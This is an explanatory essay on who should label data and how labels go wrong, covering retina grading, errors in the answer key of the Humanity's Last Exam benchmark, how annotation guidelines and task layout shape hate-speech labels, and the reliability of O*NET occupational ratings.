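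Judged by that standard, individual specialists found only 74.4% to 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the three found 88.1%, and they identified the remaining 11.9% only through discussion. False alarms were rare, so nearly all the serious mistakes were missed cases.

The majority vote did about as well as expected if the specialists' mistakes were independent. In that case, three specialists who each find 78% of cases would find 87.6% by majority vote, and five would find about 93%. Discussion among the same three specialists found more cases because one who had seen a lesion could point it out to the other two, who would have outvoted her in a vote without discussion.

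Three ophthalmologists, eye doctors without the specialists' further training in retinal disease, graded the same photographs. Their agreement with the consensus ranged from 0.80 to 0.84, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 for the specialists, on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more. The specialists' apparent advantage is small, and the comparison favoured them because they had set the consensus themselves. When the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus, the most common cause was a missed microaneurysm (36%), followed by marks such as dust on the lens (20%).

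The consensus grades could also be wrong, because the specialists discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed. If all three overlooked a lesion, the photograph kept its wrong grade and nobody counted an error, so the true share of missed cases could be higher than 11.9%. The specialists also began with different rules. Some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina as a sign of swelling that needed a referral, while the limit in the standard protocol was one. They had ample subject knowledge but lacked construct knowledge, which a few more years of clinical practice would not have given them.

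Better labels changed what the researchers could learn about their model. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. For detecting any disease, raising the resolution of the photographs improved the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus, but by only about 0.01 when measured against the majority vote. Anyone relying on the vote might have concluded that higher resolution barely helped. The researchers didn't need many of the better labels. They trained the model on 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades and used just 3,737 adjudicated ones to choose its settings.

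### Experts who write the answer key

Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models, relied on experts much more heavily. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 questions and the official answers. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted a question only if leading models failed it, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then reviewed the remaining questions in two rounds. But they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

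In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for reading scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used one of its own AI agents to search for evidence and asked outside specialists to judge answers. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

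The exam's maintainers had expected some errors, and Scale AI had already offered rewards for reports of serious ones. After the audit, the maintainers ran their own check. In a revised version of the exam's original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) put the problem at 18% and called it "expert disagreement". The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count against an answer.

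The two sides measured slightly different things. FutureHouse compared answers with the literature, which can itself be wrong, while the maintainers compared them with the opinions of further experts. The maintainers' two figures also show how much the estimate depends on the rule for combining opinions. Even the lowest estimate is high for an answer key. If the disputed 18% are errors, a model that answered every checked question correctly would score only about 82%. The audit is weak evidence about the rest of the exam, especially the 41% that is mathematics, where a proof can often settle the answer.

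The organisers probably made things worse by keeping only questions that the models got wrong. This also selects for questions that the expert got wrong, however good the experts are. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 succeeded. Suppose each attempt was a separate question and only 5% of them, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer. A model would rarely give the same wrong answer, so almost all of those 3,500 would pass the test of difficulty and make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. As models improve, a smaller share of the sound questions passes the test.

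### What gives an expert the advantage

Experts did best when the label depended on something the item didn't show. The word "president" came with a paragraph that explained it, but a gang sign did not. The scaffolder's advertisement is more like the gang sign, because it doesn't mention the crew. A team can find out whether its task needs experts by asking them to explain a few dozen labels on which they differ from other annotators. If the explanation is a fact that fits in the guidelines, cheaper annotators can use it. If it depends on a face or a street that only a local would recognise, the team still needs experts, but they need not read everything. In the Chicago study, a simple model trained on only 50 posts predicted much better than chance where students and experts would disagree (an F1 score of about 0.55, against 0.25).

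Expertise also helps more when non-experts make the same mistakes as each other, because voting cannot remove those mistakes. The crowdworkers who judged translations seem to have shared mistakes, while the headline raters mostly erred independently. In cases between these two, a small set of expert labels can correct a large set of ordinary ones. Snow and colleagues used gold labels to estimate each worker's error rates and weighted the votes accordingly, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the ordering of events.

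Feedback is the condition with the least direct evidence, because none of these studies varied it. Still, experience plausibly improves judgment mainly when people find out that they were wrong. Translators get feedback from editors and clients, but recruiters seldom learn how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so twenty years of recruiting may produce more confidence than accuracy. The retina specialists had years of training but still missed about a fifth of the cases they later agreed on, and they saw this only when colleagues pointed to the same photograph. By the end of those sessions they had settled on sharper boundaries between the grades, and all three said they had worked more precisely than doctors usually do in the clinic.

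## Who defines the construct, the people who write the instructions or the people who label?

When the retina specialists disagreed about how close a fatty deposit had to be to count as a sign of swelling, a standard protocol gave an answer. There is no such protocol for deciding whether a joke about immigrants is hateful, so the people who write the guidelines must either define "hateful" themselves or leave the definition to each annotator.

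Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, called these two approaches prescriptive and descriptive. Prescriptive guidelines set out one definition, which annotators apply whether or not they agree with it. Descriptive guidelines ask annotators for their own views. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but argue that dataset creators should choose one, because the two suit different uses. Most earlier datasets neither applied one definition consistently nor recorded the range of opinion in a way that anyone could interpret.

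### Imposing a definition or asking for opinions

The case for prescriptive guidelines is clearest when an organisation already has a rule to enforce. Social media companies moderate posts under detailed policies (the Facebook guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages), and a model trained on moderators' private opinions would enforce those opinions instead. Disagreement between annotators is also easier to act on, because it means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and a manager can fix either. A written definition also lets outsiders who think that a policy protects the wrong groups point to the sentence they want changed.

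Writing the guidelines is the main difficulty. The writer must know the subject and the data well. Even legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. The writer must also choose whose definition to impose, and can easily overlook people who had no part in the choice.

Descriptive guidelines make sense when the goal is to learn what people think. Röttger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in eight countries. Views on how harmful sexually explicit language is varied greatly, but people in every country rated support for mass murder as very harmful. A single definition of "harmful" would have hidden that contrast. Developers can also use descriptive labels to estimate how many users would object to a model's decision.

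Using labels to measure a population's opinions requires many more annotators. If 30% of a population finds a post hateful, three people chosen at random will all label it not hateful 34% of the time (0.7³), so the usual three labels per post reveal little about the population. One study described by Röttger and colleagues collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 posts. Careless answers are also harder to catch, because a mistaken click looks the same as an unusual opinion.

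Röttger and colleagues compared the approaches by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every annotator labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table uses Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
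| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. The group that received it disagreed about mostly the same posts as the group that gave personal opinions, so its members probably relied on their own views too. A team that puts a one-sentence definition above the task may therefore be collecting opinions while believing it has set a standard. The detailed guidelines did impose a standard, but the experiment did not test whether that standard was good.

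The teamwork project could use either approach. It needs prescriptive guidelines to count the jobs that meet the economist's definition. To find out what job seekers expect when they read "team player", it should instead ask a large sample of them and keep all their answers.

### The layout of the task

Even when the definition stays the same, the people who design the task influence the labels in ways they may not intend. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, the experiment mentioned in the first section, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 Americans on the crowdwork platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts, all with the same definitions and examples. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000, and each tweet received three labels per layout.

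| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

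The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Survey researchers have long known that people take shortcuts when a questionnaire allows it, and leaving a box empty is an easy one. In the two layouts where annotators went through all their tweets twice, they assigned each category more often when it came first, perhaps because they were tired by the second round.

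Kern and colleagues also compared the majority labels from different layouts. For hate speech, alpha between pairs of layouts was only 0.48 to 0.60. These values overstate the effect of layout, because different people labelled under each layout, and two groups of three would often have disagreed even with the same one. The experiment had no two groups with the same layout to serve as a baseline. The percentages in the table are better evidence, since each is based on about 9,000 labels from randomly assigned people.

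The researchers then trained a separate BERT model on each layout's labels and tested each model on labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the yes cases and on the no cases, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The one-screen labels produced the worst model for offensive language. Models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, which suggests that the five sets of labels did not reflect five different concepts. The layouts more likely changed how readily people said yes and how carefully they read.

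Other experiments confirm that order matters, but not always in the same direction. In a 2022 study by Beck and colleagues, summarised by Kern and colleagues, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech fell from 46.6% to 39.3% when the hate speech question moved from first to second. The share labelled offensive did not rise when the offensive language question came first (33.8%, against 35.4% when it came second). Eckman and colleagues report that a 2024 experiment found that the order of the items also affects labels, and they advise showing each annotator the items in a random order.

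### Examples that annotators copy

Guidelines usually include worked examples, which can narrow a definition without anyone noticing. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the questions crowdworkers wrote for 14 language datasets with the examples in their instructions. For each dataset, they identified the most common wording among the examples, such as "How long did...". On average, that wording appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of the crowdworkers' questions.

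MC-TACO is a dataset meant to test common sense about time. All three of the examples that crowdworkers were shown about the duration of events began with "How long", and so did 88% of the test questions, although a writer could also have asked "For how much time...?" In Quoref, a dataset meant to test whether a model can work out what a word refers to, crowdworkers exaggerated the pattern in the examples. About 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing, compared with 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions.

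To check whether people would have used the same wording without examples, simply because it suits the task, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students in language processing to write questions for both tasks, with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For questions about names, the figures were 32% and 8%. Only ten people took part, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it was large on both tasks.

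This matters when a model is given questions that are worded differently. Many questions in DROP, a dataset meant to test numerical reasoning, ask for the number of points or yards a football team gained. A model trained only on questions with DROP's most common wording had an F1 score of 75.7 (out of 100) on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. After training on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9. Averaged over seven datasets, adding the other questions to the training data cut the gap between the two kinds of question from 13.7 points to 4.0. Larger models were less affected, and today's are far larger than any in the study, so the gaps are probably smaller now. The crowdworkers' behaviour is less likely to have changed, and Mercor's contractors also write questions to a client's specification.

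Parmar and colleagues studied people who wrote questions. They did not test whether examples narrow how people label existing text, though it seems likely. If every example of teamwork in the guidelines came from a hospital, annotators might be slower to recognise teamwork on a building site. Parmar and colleagues suggest collecting a growing pool of varied examples and showing each annotator a different random selection.

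### Asking for a fact or a judgement

The instructions also determine what kind of question annotators think they are answering. Suppose a block of flats bans large dogs, and a developer wants to detect violations in photographs. The developer could ask annotators whether the dog is large and have a program apply the ban, or show annotators the ban and ask whether the dog breaks it. Logically, both questions should get the same answer.

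*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people who report an item's features and people who judge whether it breaks a rule produce different labels. The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code and a policy for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or comments. Twenty workers on Mechanical Turk said which of the features each item had, without seeing the code. If a worker reported at least one, the researchers counted that worker's label as a violation. Another twenty workers saw the code and said directly whether each item broke it.

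Workers who only reported features produced more violations than the other group under all four codes. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for 38% of individual meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features workers disagreed about.

Arithmetic could explain some of this gap. If a worker wrongly reports each of three absent features 5% of the time, the program will find a violation in 14% of items that contain none (1 − 0.95³), whereas a worker who makes one overall judgement has only one chance to be wrong. But people who saw the code were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features, so arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

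Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some other causes. The difference remained when they told the first group what the features were for, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. It also did not matter whether people judged the violation before or after listing the features, or whether the question was about compliance instead of violation. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could get somebody into trouble. Wrongly calling a medium-sized dog "large" matters little in a description, but when someone is applying a ban, it could force a tenant to give up the dog.

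The difference carried over to models, and those trained on features wrongly reported violations more often under every code when measured against people's direct judgements. On average, accuracy fell as much as it did when 20% to 40% of the training labels were corrupted or at least half of the data was discarded. For comments, changing the question put to labellers improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

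These tests treat the direct judgements as correct. That is reasonable for a system meant to replace a human judge, but a landlord who wants strict enforcement might prefer the labels based on features. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which way of judging is better. They recommend that anyone who releases a dataset publish the question annotators answered, because users cannot otherwise tell which kind of label it contains. They found the same pattern in comment models tested on a larger existing dataset. An independent replication with other annotators would be more informative, because all the workers came from one platform.

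### Measuring where disagreement comes from

These experiments changed the instructions and measured the effect. Chew and colleagues hope that such measurements will grow into a "science of labeling", with theories and accumulated evidence about what works. A team whose guidelines are already fixed, however, needs to know why its annotators disagree under them.

Their basic model assumes that each item has one true label. To allow for several, they give annotator i her own true label for item j:

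μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

μⱼ is the reading that people share, and δᵢⱼ is the lasting difference between that reading and the annotator's own. Her labels can also contain errors. An annotator who believes that sarcasm is not offensive has a different standard (δ), while one who believes it is offensive but often misses it makes errors by her own standard. Both can label a sarcastic remark "not offensive", so a single round of labelling cannot distinguish them.

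Chew and colleagues therefore used VariErr, a dataset annotated in two rounds. In the first round, four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and gave a reason for each label. Two months later they judged everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them. If an annotator rejected her own earlier label, she had made an error by her own standard.

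Measured against the consensus, errors varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). The odds of an error were nine times higher for ambiguous items, but the researchers identified those items partly from the pattern of labels, so some of this relationship is circular. Measured by annotators' own standards, errors varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). Annotators were also somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, even though they departed from the consensus most often on those items.

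The researchers then analysed who accepted whose labels. A typical judge accepted about 90% of the labels on a typical item. The variation around that figure had four sources.

| Source of variation in acceptance | Variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the judge was | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| How well a particular judge and labeller matched | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that this task is closer to having several truths than one. Their figures only partly support this. Under their test, a task with several truths should show far more variation from labellers, and from matches between labellers and judges, than from items. Here, items accounted for nearly four times as much variation as those two sources combined. The largest source was the judges' strictness, and a strict judge may share everyone else's idea of the right answer but demand a better reason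 for it. With only four annotators, the estimates of how people differ are also rough. The researchers warn that two people may accept each other's labels because they use the same shortcut rather than because they share a valid reading.

The method can help a team decide how to respond to disagreement. When most of the variation comes from items, the team should clarify its instructions and remove unclear items. When it comes from lasting differences between people, more guidelines of the same kind may not help, and the team has to decide whose reading it wants. But VariErr is unusual in having both reasons and a second round. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) notes that researchers still have no clear way to identify the structure of disagreement from ordinary annotation records.

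### Whose idea of toxicity?

A growing number of researchers, who call their position perspectivism, think dataset builders should keep annotators' different answers. Fleisig and colleagues argue that some questions have no single true label, because reasonable people can understand the task perfectly and still disagree. For these questions, a majority vote removes noise but also ignores that some annotators have more to lose than others from the model's mistakes.

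*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers published at seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and concludes that agreement among labelers is often manufactured. Crowdworkers report guessing what requesters want because requesters refuse to pay for unusual answers. This is a particular problem for descriptive guidelines, which ask for workers' own views, because workers who fear losing their pay may not give them.

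Munir and colleagues also object to how researchers choose experts. They find that projects usually look for professional qualifications and overlook people who know a subject from experience, like the outreach worker who could read gang signs in Chicago. In one study they cite, academic and clinical experts labeled simplified texts meant for people with intellectual disabilities and overestimated how well those readers would understand them.

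That is a strong example, but it depends on there being a correct answer, since a reader either understands a text or does not. The review's most striking number, that people with lived experience are 1.9 times as accurate as paid crowdworkers on specialised tasks, also depends on this. Elsewhere the review cites the same source for a different claim, a comparison of volunteers with paid workers. These cases support choosing experts differently, but they do not show that conflicting labels can all be right.

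Critics of perspectivism start from this difference. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, which a team should fix, from disagreement inherent in the task, which it should record. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) gives whether a bill passed as an example of a question with a verifiable answer, for which a project can sensibly weight annotators by accuracy and settle on one label. It adds that the boundary between such tasks and others "remains poorly defined". Some perspectivists concede the point about errors. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) acknowledges that anyone working with individual labels faces the problem of telling mistakes from valid differences.

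The critics also argue that a system must act. A website either removes a comment or leaves it up, however many opinions its developers have recorded. Suppose 100 people read a comment about an ethnic group that 20 of them belong to. Sixteen of those 20 call the comment toxic, and so do 14 of the other 80.

| Rule for removing the comment | Result |
|---|---|
| More than half of all readers call it toxic (30%) | Stays |
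| More than a quarter of all readers call it toxic (30%) | Removed |
| More than half of the group it describes call it toxic (80%) | Removed |
| It breaks the site's written policy | Depends on the policy |

If the website keeps all 100 answers instead of only the majority label, it can compare the first three rules. To choose a rule, someone still has to decide how much the targeted group's view should count and how to weigh a wrongly deleted comment against an insult left in place.

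Perspectivists have tools for making that choice openly. In "jury learning", which Gordon and colleagues created in 2022, a developer specifies the make-up of a jury, and a model predicts how people with those characteristics would label each comment. Munir and colleagues report that changing the jury altered 14% of toxicity decisions.

A jury defined by demographic groups may still represent people poorly. Fleisig and colleagues cite studies in which race helped predict disagreement about hate speech, but gender and education did not. People's use of social media and whether they thought toxic content was a problem were also good predictors. *Who and What?* (2026) finds that much of the variation in labels may come from how individuals respond to particular items, rather than from annotators' characteristics or the items alone. A model that predicts "the view of young women" could therefore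 misrepresent many young women.

The two sides agree on several points. Fleisig and colleagues accept that a system can produce a single output, that untrained people should not label medical data, and that some answers are unacceptable. A picture of a painted bird may be labeled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". They complain that toxicity projects rarely state which answers they rule out. Their critics accept that some disagreement is informative.

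The two remaining differences are about what "toxic" means and what to assume when nobody knows why an annotator disagreed. If "toxic" means "breaks this policy", an annotator can be wrong about it. If it means "would drive people out of the conversation", the reactions of the people concerned are the evidence, and an outside expert's opinion counts for less. When the reason for a disagreement is unknown, critics tend to treat the odd answer as an error, while perspectivists tend to keep it. Asking the annotator for a reason, or repeating the item later as Harvey and colleagues suggest, would often settle the matter with less effort than arguing about it.

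A website may do best to use both approaches in turn. It could first ask a broad sample of users, including the groups that receive the most abuse, for their views on a few hundred comments. It could then write a policy explaining how it resolved the disagreements, and train annotators to apply it. Users who dislike the policy could see what they were objecting to, which they cannot do when toxicity is defined by whatever three anonymous workers agreed on. The website should also tell the annotators that their labels will decide which comments it removes, since Balagopalan and colleagues' workers answered differently when they were judging whether a rule had been violated.

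## Who should rate the skills a job requires?

A website can settle what counts as toxic by writing a policy, but nobody can settle in that way how much deductive reasoning a nurse's job takes. Somebody has to judge it. The best-known collection of such judgments is the Occupational Information Network, or O\*NET, which the US Department of Labor launched in 1998 and which now covers more than 900 occupations. Career counsellors and employers use it, as do researchers who estimate which work AI can do. (ESCO, which many models that read job advertisements rely on, is its European counterpart.)

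O\*NET replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, whose analysts visited workplaces to watch and interview workers. Handel (2016), in *The O\*NET content model*, explains that these visits took so much time and money that the 1977 edition mostly repeated older ratings, many from the 1950s and 1960s. O\*NET's designers planned to send questionnaires to job incumbents, the people who do each job. But the questions about abilities proved too abstract for incumbents, so analysts answered those. In 2006, analysts began to rate skills as well.

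| Who supplies the ratings | What they rate |
|---|---|
| Job incumbents, or other experts on the occupation | Tasks, work activities, knowledge, working conditions, education and training |
| Eight trained analysts | 52 abilities, such as deductive reasoning and static strength, and 35 skills, such as negotiation and programming |
| A language model combined with human experts | 21 work styles, which resemble personality traits |

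Incumbents used to rate work styles too. *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings* (Putka, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer method, which has produced ratings for 891 occupations.

Each analyst scores an ability or skill for importance, from 1 to 5, and for the level the job requires, from 1 to 7. Today's analysts read written information about the occupation, much of it from incumbents' questionnaires, and do not watch or interview anyone. According to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), an expert panel's review of O\*NET, eight psychologists chose the work activities and conditions relevant to each ability. Researchers then removed any that incumbents had rated as unimportant. The analysts therefore know the occupation only second-hand, and anything incumbents misreport about their work can affect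 the skill ratings.

### Knowing the job and knowing the concept

Burgoyne and Reeder (2025), in *O\*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities*, give three reasons for having incumbents rate tasks and trained analysts rate abilities and skills. Incumbents know the daily work best, analysts probably understand the ability and skill constructs better, and incumbents may inflate their ratings. The Department of Labor also chose analysts to rate skills because of cost, but the National Research Council found no published comparison of what the two groups cost.

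Some direct evidence suggests that incumbents are the right people to ask about tasks. *Job analysis ratings and criterion-related validity* (Weekley, Labrador and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1996 study in which incumbents reported the frequency of their tasks more accurately than observers did. It also cites a review of 49 studies in which analysts agreed with one another more than incumbents did, even about tasks. But the 1996 study measured accuracy, which matters more here than agreement.

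The evidence about constructs is less clear. In a 2007 study by Lievens and Sanchez, consultants trained on a shared frame of reference agreed more about the competencies a job requires, and distinguished better between those competencies, than untrained consultants did. This supports the claim that construct knowledge improves ratings, but it doesn't show that analysts have to do the rating, because incumbents could take the training too.

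Untrained employees disagree a great deal about what their jobs require. *Interrater Agreement of Incumbent Job Specification Importance Ratings*, a dissertation, analysed the ratings of 38,041 US federal employees in 61 occupations and found less than acceptable agreement in nearly every case. Agreement depended little on how abstract a requirement was, so difficulty with abstract concepts alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The most likely explanation was that each job title covered several different kinds of work.

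Lievens, Sanchez and colleagues (2010), in *Lack of Consensus among Competency Ratings of the Same Occupation*, tested a similar idea on 192 incumbents in 64 occupations. They expected more disagreement in occupations that let people shape their own work. The complexity, context and activities of the occupation accounted for 25% of the variance associated with differences between incumbents' ratings. Agreement was highest in occupations where people operate equipment or deal directly with the public, which often follow fixed procedures. With about three incumbents per occupation, the estimate is rough, and the other 75% could include much ordinary error. Still, some of the disagreement seems to reflect real differences between jobs. A school nurse and an intensive-care nurse can rate how much negotiation their work takes differently and both be right, but eight analysts who read one description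 of nursing won't learn from it that the two jobs differ.

O\*NET publishes only the average for each occupation, as Handel points out, so its users cannot see such differences either. The average works well enough for a career counsellor who wants to know what a typical nurse's job requires, but poorly for somebody matching an applicant to a particular ward.

The National Research Council's panel also noticed that O\*NET applied its own reasons inconsistently. If analysts judge abstract traits better, it is odd that incumbents were rating work styles such as integrity at the time. If incumbents inflate skill ratings, they have as much reason to exaggerate how serious a mistake in their job would be, yet they still rate that.

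### Do workers inflate their ratings?

The main evidence of inflation comes from an experiment by Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues (2004), in *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis*. They surveyed 494 clerical workers at a large public organisation in the United States and analysed the answers of the 431 who worked full-time and had been there for over a year. The survey divided the job into 12 components, each with 4 to 13 statements, and asked which statements were part of the respondent's job. Half the workers, chosen at random, saw statements of tasks, such as "maintain appointment calendars". The other half saw the same statements with "ability to" in front.

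Those two words led workers to accept more statements as abilities than as tasks in 11 of the 12 components, with an average difference of 0.80 statements per component (d = 0.52, about half a standard deviation). The researchers had also planted 14 bogus statements describing work nobody in the organisation did, such as "matrix files and court records for archiving purposes". Workers accepted an average of 1.00 of these when worded as tasks and 2.04 when worded as abilities.

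A longer list of abilities may not be inflated, because people may need abilities they seldom use. Morgeson and colleagues tried to exclude such abilities by asking what the job typically requires, and infrequent use can't explain why people claimed abilities that no job there involved. But the researchers acknowledge that without a true score, nobody can be sure how much of the difference is inflation.

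They also gave the genuine statements to 36 supervisors and 12 trained analysts, who did not consistently accept more abilities than tasks, and the average difference was tiny (d = 0.06). This supports the idea that people exaggerate mainly about their own jobs, although with only 48 people, the test had about a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one among the clerks.

Burgoyne and Reeder cite the experiment as evidence that some incumbents deliberately inflate ratings to influence decisions about pay and training, but the experiment did not test that claim. The clerks believed their answers would only help update job examinations, so they had little to gain, and Morgeson and colleagues say the inflation may have been unconscious. They expect more inflation when pay is at stake, which is plausible but remains a prediction.

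The harm also depends on whether inflation varies between occupations. If everyone adds half a point, the published levels are too high, but the ranking of occupations is still right. If lawyers add a point and cleaners add nothing, the ranking is wrong too, and a model trained on the ratings would learn the error. An experiment on clerks alone cannot show whether inflation varies in this way.

Tsacoumis and Van Iddekinge (2006), in *A Comparison of Incumbent and Analyst Ratings of O\*NET Skills*, compared incumbents' and analysts' skill ratings more directly, across a large sample of occupations. The incumbents gave higher average ratings and agreed less with one another. These differences were statistically significant, but Tsacoumis and Van Iddekinge considered them too small to matter in practice and called the two sets of ratings very similar. They recommended choosing between the groups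 on other grounds. Neither the official summary nor the National Research Council's account gives the size of the differences.

If the description is fair, inflation is a weak reason to have analysts rather than workers rate skills. A better reason is that eight analysts can rate a hundred occupations without anyone having to recruit dozens of workers in each.

### What a reliability of 0.98 means

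Burgoyne and Reeder's December 2025 report covers the latest round of ability ratings, in which eight analysts rated 52 abilities for each of 78 occupations. For 679 of the 4,056 pairs of ability and occupation, such as peripheral vision for tax preparers, at least six analysts gave the lowest possible importance score.

The analysts agreed closely. The median standard deviation of their scores for the same ability in the same occupation was 0.35 points, the spread that results when seven analysts give the same score and the eighth differs by one point. The median reliability was 0.98 for both importance and level.

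This figure describes the average of eight analysts, which is steadier than any one analyst's score. The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two. If one analyst's ratings have reliability r, and the analysts' errors are independent, the average of k analysts has reliability

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Solving for r, with k = 8 and R = 0.98, gives

r = R / [k − (k − 1)R] = 0.98 / (8 − 7 × 0.98) = 0.98 / 1.14 ≈ 0.86

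A reliability of 0.86 for a single analyst is still high. O\*NET's target is 0.80 for the average of eight analysts, which implies only 0.33 for one.

The 0.98 also measures analysts' agreement on something fairly easy to judge, the order of the 52 abilities within one occupation. Almost anybody would say that a historian needs written comprehension more than explosive strength. But people who compare occupations need to know whether analysts put the occupations in the same order on one ability. Burgoyne and Reeder calculate this too, from 965 sets of occupation ratings over ten rounds. The median for eight analysts is 0.93 for importance and 0.95 for level, but the figure is much lower for some abilities.

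| Ability (importance ratings) | Reliability of one analyst | Reliability of the average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Static strength | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Written comprehension | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Near vision | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Selective attention | 0.17 | 0.62 |

The typical error in the analysts' average rating was 0.13 points for both selective attention and static strength. But the average ratings vary much less across occupations for selective attention, with a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, compared with about 0.9 for static strength. The same error therefore obscures more of the real differences in selective attention, and a ranking of occupations by that ability contains a good deal of noise.

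The more serious problem is that the analysts' errors are not independent. Analysts can see the previous average ratings for any occupation that has been through an earlier round, and only 20 of the 78 occupations in the latest round counted as new. Suppose that 60% of the variation in an analyst's unaided ratings is true and 40% is error, giving her a reliability of 0.60. If she averages her own judgment with a previous rating that is about right, her errors halve and their variance falls to a quarter, from 40 to 10. Her reliability then appears to be 60 / (60 + 10), or 0.86, though she understands the job no better.

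The previous rating may also be out of date. If an ability scored 4 last time and now deserves a 3, analysts who choose the midpoint will all rate it 3.5, so they will agree closely but be half a point too high.

Nobody has published how much weight the analysts give to the earlier figures, but the ratings of new occupations give some indication. In Burgoyne and Reeder (2024), *O\*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Skills*, 21 of 101 occupations were new, and the analysts' level ratings varied too much to meet O\*NET's standard in 0.96% of cases. That share was zero in the previous round and 0.86% in the round before that, when 32 of 80 occupations were new. Burgoyne and Reeder suggest that agreement dropped because the new occupations had no earlier averages.

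The drop is small, however, and in the 2025 round the analysts' reliability was above 0.80 for every occupation except fishing and hunting workers. They evidently agree well even without earlier ratings. But they share the same training and read the same documents, and the National Research Council warned that simplified documents could produce agreement by leaving out relevant facts.

The rating scales can also lead all eight analysts to make the same mistake. On the reading comprehension scale shown in the panel's review, an example near the bottom is reading step-by-step instructions for completing a form, and one near the top is reading a journal article about surgery. A surgeon may find that article easy, while a Nobel laureate in literature may not understand it, and many people cannot follow the instructions on a complicated tax form. The scale therefore mixes difficulty with subject.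 A 2003 study cited by the National Research Council found that some scales consistently placed examples from medicine, law and science near the top, regardless of their difficulty. Analysts who follow such scales faithfully will agree that professional jobs need higher levels of skill.

### Evidence that the ratings are valid

Convergent evidence would come from people who learned about the same jobs in a different way. Tsacoumis and Van Iddekinge's comparison of incumbents and analysts comes closest, because the two groups have different knowledge and motives. The comparison would be stronger if the analysts' documents did not draw on incumbents' answers. O\*NET could send a few analysts to workplaces in, say, fifty occupations, hide the earlier ratings from them, and compare their scores with those of analysts who had only read the documents. In 2010 the National Research Council listed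 the effect of watching or interviewing workers among its unanswered questions.

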